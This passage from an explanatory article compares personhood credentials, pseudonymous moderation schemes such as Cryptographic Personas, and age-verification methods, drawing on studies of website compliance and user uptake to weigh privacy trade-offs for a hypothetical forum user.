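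IPTF has built a prototype that accepts several kinds of ID and takes a refundable deposit of 0.1 ether, Ethereum's currency, for each identity. After enrolment, a holder can keep making proofs even if the original issuer shuts down or turns hostile. This would protect a dissident whose government cancelled their passport. IPTF presents the costs as matching Buterin's proposal, but they rise more slowly. Ten identities require ten times the deposit for one, while Buterin would charge a hundred times as much.

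IPTF also plans to add vouching. Each member could vouch for two newcomers in total, and each newcomer would need three vouches. An attacker with 300 fake members would have 600 vouches, enough for 200 more fakes. Those would have 400 vouches, enough for 133 more, and so on, but the attacker could never add more than 600 fakes in total this way.

The prototype has the same weakness to coercion as the older World ID, because a holder's secret is enough to expose their past pseudonyms. Holders who lose the secret can't recover their identity. The prototype also doesn't currently check the age and nationality that holders enter.

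Plural identity also stops working if one kind of ID becomes so common that services can demand it alone. Buterin sees this as the biggest danger of systems that aim to be universal. World has verified about one person in 450, so it is far from that point globally. A national wallet held by almost every adult would be much closer, even with better cryptography.

### Fresh names that a moderator can still ban

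Thomas, Kempinski and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptographic Personas*, take a different approach and let people use as many names as they like while keeping bans effective. They build on an earlier protocol called zk-Promises. One of the team describes how that protocol works in a related system for the messaging app Signal, Shroyer, in *Wispy*. Applied to Ruth's forum, it would go roughly like this:

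1. Ruth's phone keeps a private record that includes whether she is banned. A public list contains only a scrambled version of it.
2. When she posts, the phone computes a name from her secret key and a random number. If it reuses the number, she keeps the same name. If it picks a new one, nobody can connect the new name with the old.
3. The phone attaches a ticket to the post, and a zero-knowledge proof that her record is on the list, that she isn't banned and that she has applied every earlier decision about her posts.
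4. If the post breaks the rules, a moderator publishes the ticket with an instruction to ban its owner.
5. Before the next post, Ruth's phone has to look for her tickets on the public list and update her record. Once the record contains a ban, the phone can't produce a valid proof under any name.

The moderator never learns whose ticket it was. Ruth can't reuse an old copy of her record either, because each update reveals a one-time number that the system will not accept again.

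The one-account rule gives each person one record and one public name, but a forum could separate the two. It could use a personhood credential to keep one hidden record per person, while letting them write about epilepsy under one name and divorce under another. In Signal, group membership serves the same purpose as the credential. An open forum would need some limit at sign-up, because otherwise a banned user could register again with a new key.

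But personas don't show how many people are speaking. One person with twenty names could make an unpopular opinion look popular, which is the deception that Adler and colleagues most want to prevent. Personas would suit a support group better than a product-review site. Shroyer handles polls separately. The server supplies a number, so that a member who votes again changes their vote instead of adding another.

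The proofs also take more computation than an ordinary login. Thomas and colleagues reduced the delay by having the phone do the most demanding computation in advance, and cut the server's work by combining proofs. They built the system into Signal and Slack and concluded that it is efficient enough to deploy.

Only members who aren't banned could have written a given post, so a malicious moderator could ban people until few possible authors were left. A ban could also reveal which names belong to the same person, since they would all stop posting at the same moment. In Wispy, the relay server that passes on each post would see the sender's internet address unless the sender used an anonymous network.

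Shroyer's phone software also stores the random numbers behind earlier names, and a user can present one to prove they wrote a post. Someone holding the phone could use the numbers the same way. If Ruth deleted them, that person would probably need the server's records too.

Shroyer says the system offers no protection against someone who recognises writing style, and suggests having a language model reword posts. Buterin has published anonymously by writing in another language and translating the text with a model on his own computer. He thinks AI makes extra pseudonyms more necessary, because one mistake can reveal who is behind a name. But new pseudonyms help people who write a lot much less than people who write little, since an agent can often link a prolific writer's new name to the old one.

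### What services use instead

The five things a credential can add to an agent's evidence are also a way to compare it with other checks. The last row of the table assumes a credential that meets Adler and colleagues' definition and a service that allows one account for life.

| Check | Shared identifier | One lasting account | Fewer decoys | Disclosed facts | Path to a named record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
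| None | No | No | No | None | The internet provider |
| Behavioural tracking | Often, through the browser or device | No | Some, but AI is getting better at imitating people | Device, habits and rough location | The internet provider, or a tracker that knows the name |
| Phone number | Yes | Weakly, since people can get new numbers | Some | Usually the country | The phone company, or a leaked list |
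| Face check | Yes, if someone keeps the image | Only if the service compares faces | Some | The face and an estimated age | Any named photograph that matches |
| Uploaded document | Yes, the document number | Yes, if the service checks for repeats | Some, but AI can fake the images | Name, date of birth and more | The document itself |
| Personhood credential | No | Yes | Yes | Usually the issuer | None from the credential itself |

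The credential is better for Ruth than an uploaded document in almost every way. Its advantage over a phone number is less clear. The forum and the dating app can use her number to link her accounts, but she can get a second number and start again. A credential that allowed several accounts would be better than a phone number both at preventing that link and at letting her start again.

Having no check at all is best for her privacy, but the forum may fill up with bots, and the operator may turn to behavioural tracking instead. Such tracking is easy to overlook because users don't have to do anything, and it can follow them from site to site without their knowledge.

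Charging a small fee is another option, but Adler and colleagues object that it burdens poorer people most and doesn't deter profitable scams. A card payment also gives the bank a record of the purchase.

### What websites chose when the law required a check

Recent age-verification laws show which checks websites pick when they have to use one. The comparison is imperfect, since proving that someone is over 18 is different from proving that they are a unique person, but the websites faced a similar choice between intrusive and anonymous proofs.

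Twenty-five US states had age verification laws in force by January 2026, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (Liu and Scheffler, 2026). Eighteen of them allow any "reasonable commercial method", sixteen accept traditional identity documents and thirteen accept digital ones. Eighteen forbid keeping personal information after the check. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law by six votes to three.

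*X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026) examined 154 of the most visited pornographic sites in four European countries. The table shows how many sites checked ages and which methods they offered. Many sites offered more than one method.

| Country | Sites that checked ages | Face age estimation | Identity document | Credit card | National electronic ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
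| UK | 69 | 60 | 14 | 28 | 0 |
| France | 38 | 36 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Germany | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Italy | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Most sites in the three EU countries did not check, though the law required them to. Those that did mostly asked for a face scan, and none used a government's electronic identity system.

Some also advertised "double anonymity", in which the company checking ages supposedly can't see which site the visitor wants and the site can't see who the visitor is. French and Italian rules require sites to offer this option. Of the sites that checked ages, 29 of 38 offered it in France and all four did in Italy, compared with 40 of 69 in the UK and 3 of 7 in Germany. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a legal requirement can push sites to make age checks more private. Lavermicocca and colleagues add that users mostly can't verify that the checks are anonymous.

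A face check can bring behavioural tracking with it. *Papers, Please*, a Georgia Tech study of age checks in the United States, found that Yoti was the most common provider, used on more than 60% of the sites with checks. Yoti collected enough detail about browsers and devices that the researchers think it could probably recognise a particular device. It also passed data to other companies, including some that locate internet addresses or process card payments. When people proved their age with a credit card, the payment company Stripe learned which site they were trying to visit. Yoti later told the researchers that it had fixed this.

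Websites may prefer face scans because the scans drive away fewer visitors. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,635 adults for what looked like a study of R-rated romantic films and asked them to prove their age through a mock service that sent no data anywhere (*Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*).

| Check | Share who completed it |
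|---|---|
| Ticking a box | 99% |
| Age estimated from an email address | 86% |
| Age estimated from the face | 51% |
| Government ID | 23% |
| Government ID, with a promise to use it only for this check | 24% |
| Government ID, with a further promise to delete it | 27% |
| Government ID, with a check that the person is live | 18% |

The differences between the first three ID rows were not statistically significant, so promises about data made little or no difference. People might behave differently on a site they use every day, where they would lose more by leaving. Still, a site that asked for ID would keep about half as many adults as one that scanned faces, and about a quarter as many as one that let people tick a box.

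### Whether easier proofs would mean more checks

Adler and colleagues argue that credentials could prevent more invasive checks. As AI gets better at passing for human, services will want more proof that their users are human, and without an anonymous option they may ask for identity documents and face scans. The European sites support this argument, because when the law required them to check users, they chose methods that reveal far more than a credential would.

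Civil-liberties groups fear that the easier proof is to give, the more often people will be asked for it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) has published a guide to opposing age-verification laws. Woodhull Freedom Foundation's *Online Age Verification Is Not the Same as 'Flashing Your ID'* (2024) argues that such checks restrict adults' access to lawful speech. The comparison in its title fails partly because a liquor-store clerk who glances at a driving licence doesn't keep a copy or send the details to other companies.

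There is already some evidence that age checks spread beyond the states that require them. The Georgia Tech team found age-verification software on more than 500 sites when it visited from New York, which had no law requiring age checks, compared with more than 1,500 from Texas and Georgia, which did. Most of the 500 were subject to laws in other states and seem to have applied the same check everywhere. But when the team visited from Texas and Georgia, it could detect a check on fewer than 15% of the sites that described themselves as adult.

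The experiment by Lin and colleagues helps explain both sides' fears. When they can, sites avoid checks that drive away half or three-quarters of their visitors. If a personhood proof took one tap and nearly everyone completed it, sites would have much less reason to avoid requiring it. The experiment did not test such a proof, so it does not show how many people would accept one.

Suppose Ruth uses forty services, ten of which ask for her phone number and thirty of which ask for nothing. If a credential replaced the phone number at the ten, those services would lose an identifier they could match. If twenty of the others then required the credential and allowed one account for life, she would lose the chance to start again with a new account at those twenty. Whether she gained overall would depend on which services they were, since she might not mind losing that chance at a shop but would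 mind losing it at the epilepsy forum.

Some people would also lose access. This Week in Security's *Papers, please* points out that age checks can lock people out of accounts they opened long ago. Porcelli notes that a government could cancel someone's identity data, preventing them from getting new proofs, and the Georgia Tech team raises the same danger for digital driving licences. A draft submitted to the IETF (2026) warns that requiring credentials from everyone on every platform would concentrate large amounts of sensitive data at a few intermediaries. It adds that a service must locate its users before it can tell which country's law applies.

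Adler and colleagues acknowledge several of these risks: hostile governments might deny credentials to dissidents, people without credentials might have their views dismissed as disinformation, and services could use credentials as a pretext to trick people into uploading ID. They also concede that sites can still track and sometimes identify people by other means. They suggest that exclusion is less likely if services use credentials to unlock extra features and leave basic access open to everyone. An assessor should therefore ask what a person can still do on a service without the credential, and whether the service will drop any existing check when it introduces the new one.

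### What people trust

People may not choose the most private check even when they can. The 2025 study of credential design also included interviews with 23 people, mostly from the United States and Europe. After the researchers explained personhood credentials, participants generally preferred to get one with a government ID, which they found familiar and reliable. Social media and AI chatbots were exceptions. For chatbots, a phone number was the most popular choice, followed by an iris scan.

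Several participants liked the idea of keeping out bots. One earned money from online surveys and suspected that bots were taking survey places from her, and another was tired of meeting them in games. But others worried about how much power issuers would have, or weren't sure what data the new systems kept. One woman who had heard of World ID said she would stick with email or traditional checks because "I know what they are keeping". She also lived too far from an Orb.

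The interview group was small and unusually well educated, and 65% had a background in technology, so the general public may find the systems even harder to judge. The group's preference for government ID contrasts with the experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which about three-quarters of people refused to show it. The interviews asked about services such as banks, hospitals and government portals, while the experiment asked people to show ID to watch film clips, which may explain much of the difference.

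Adler and colleagues warn that if credentials are awkward to use, companies may steer people towards easier checks that reveal more about them. A phone number takes seconds to type, and almost everyone already understands how it works.
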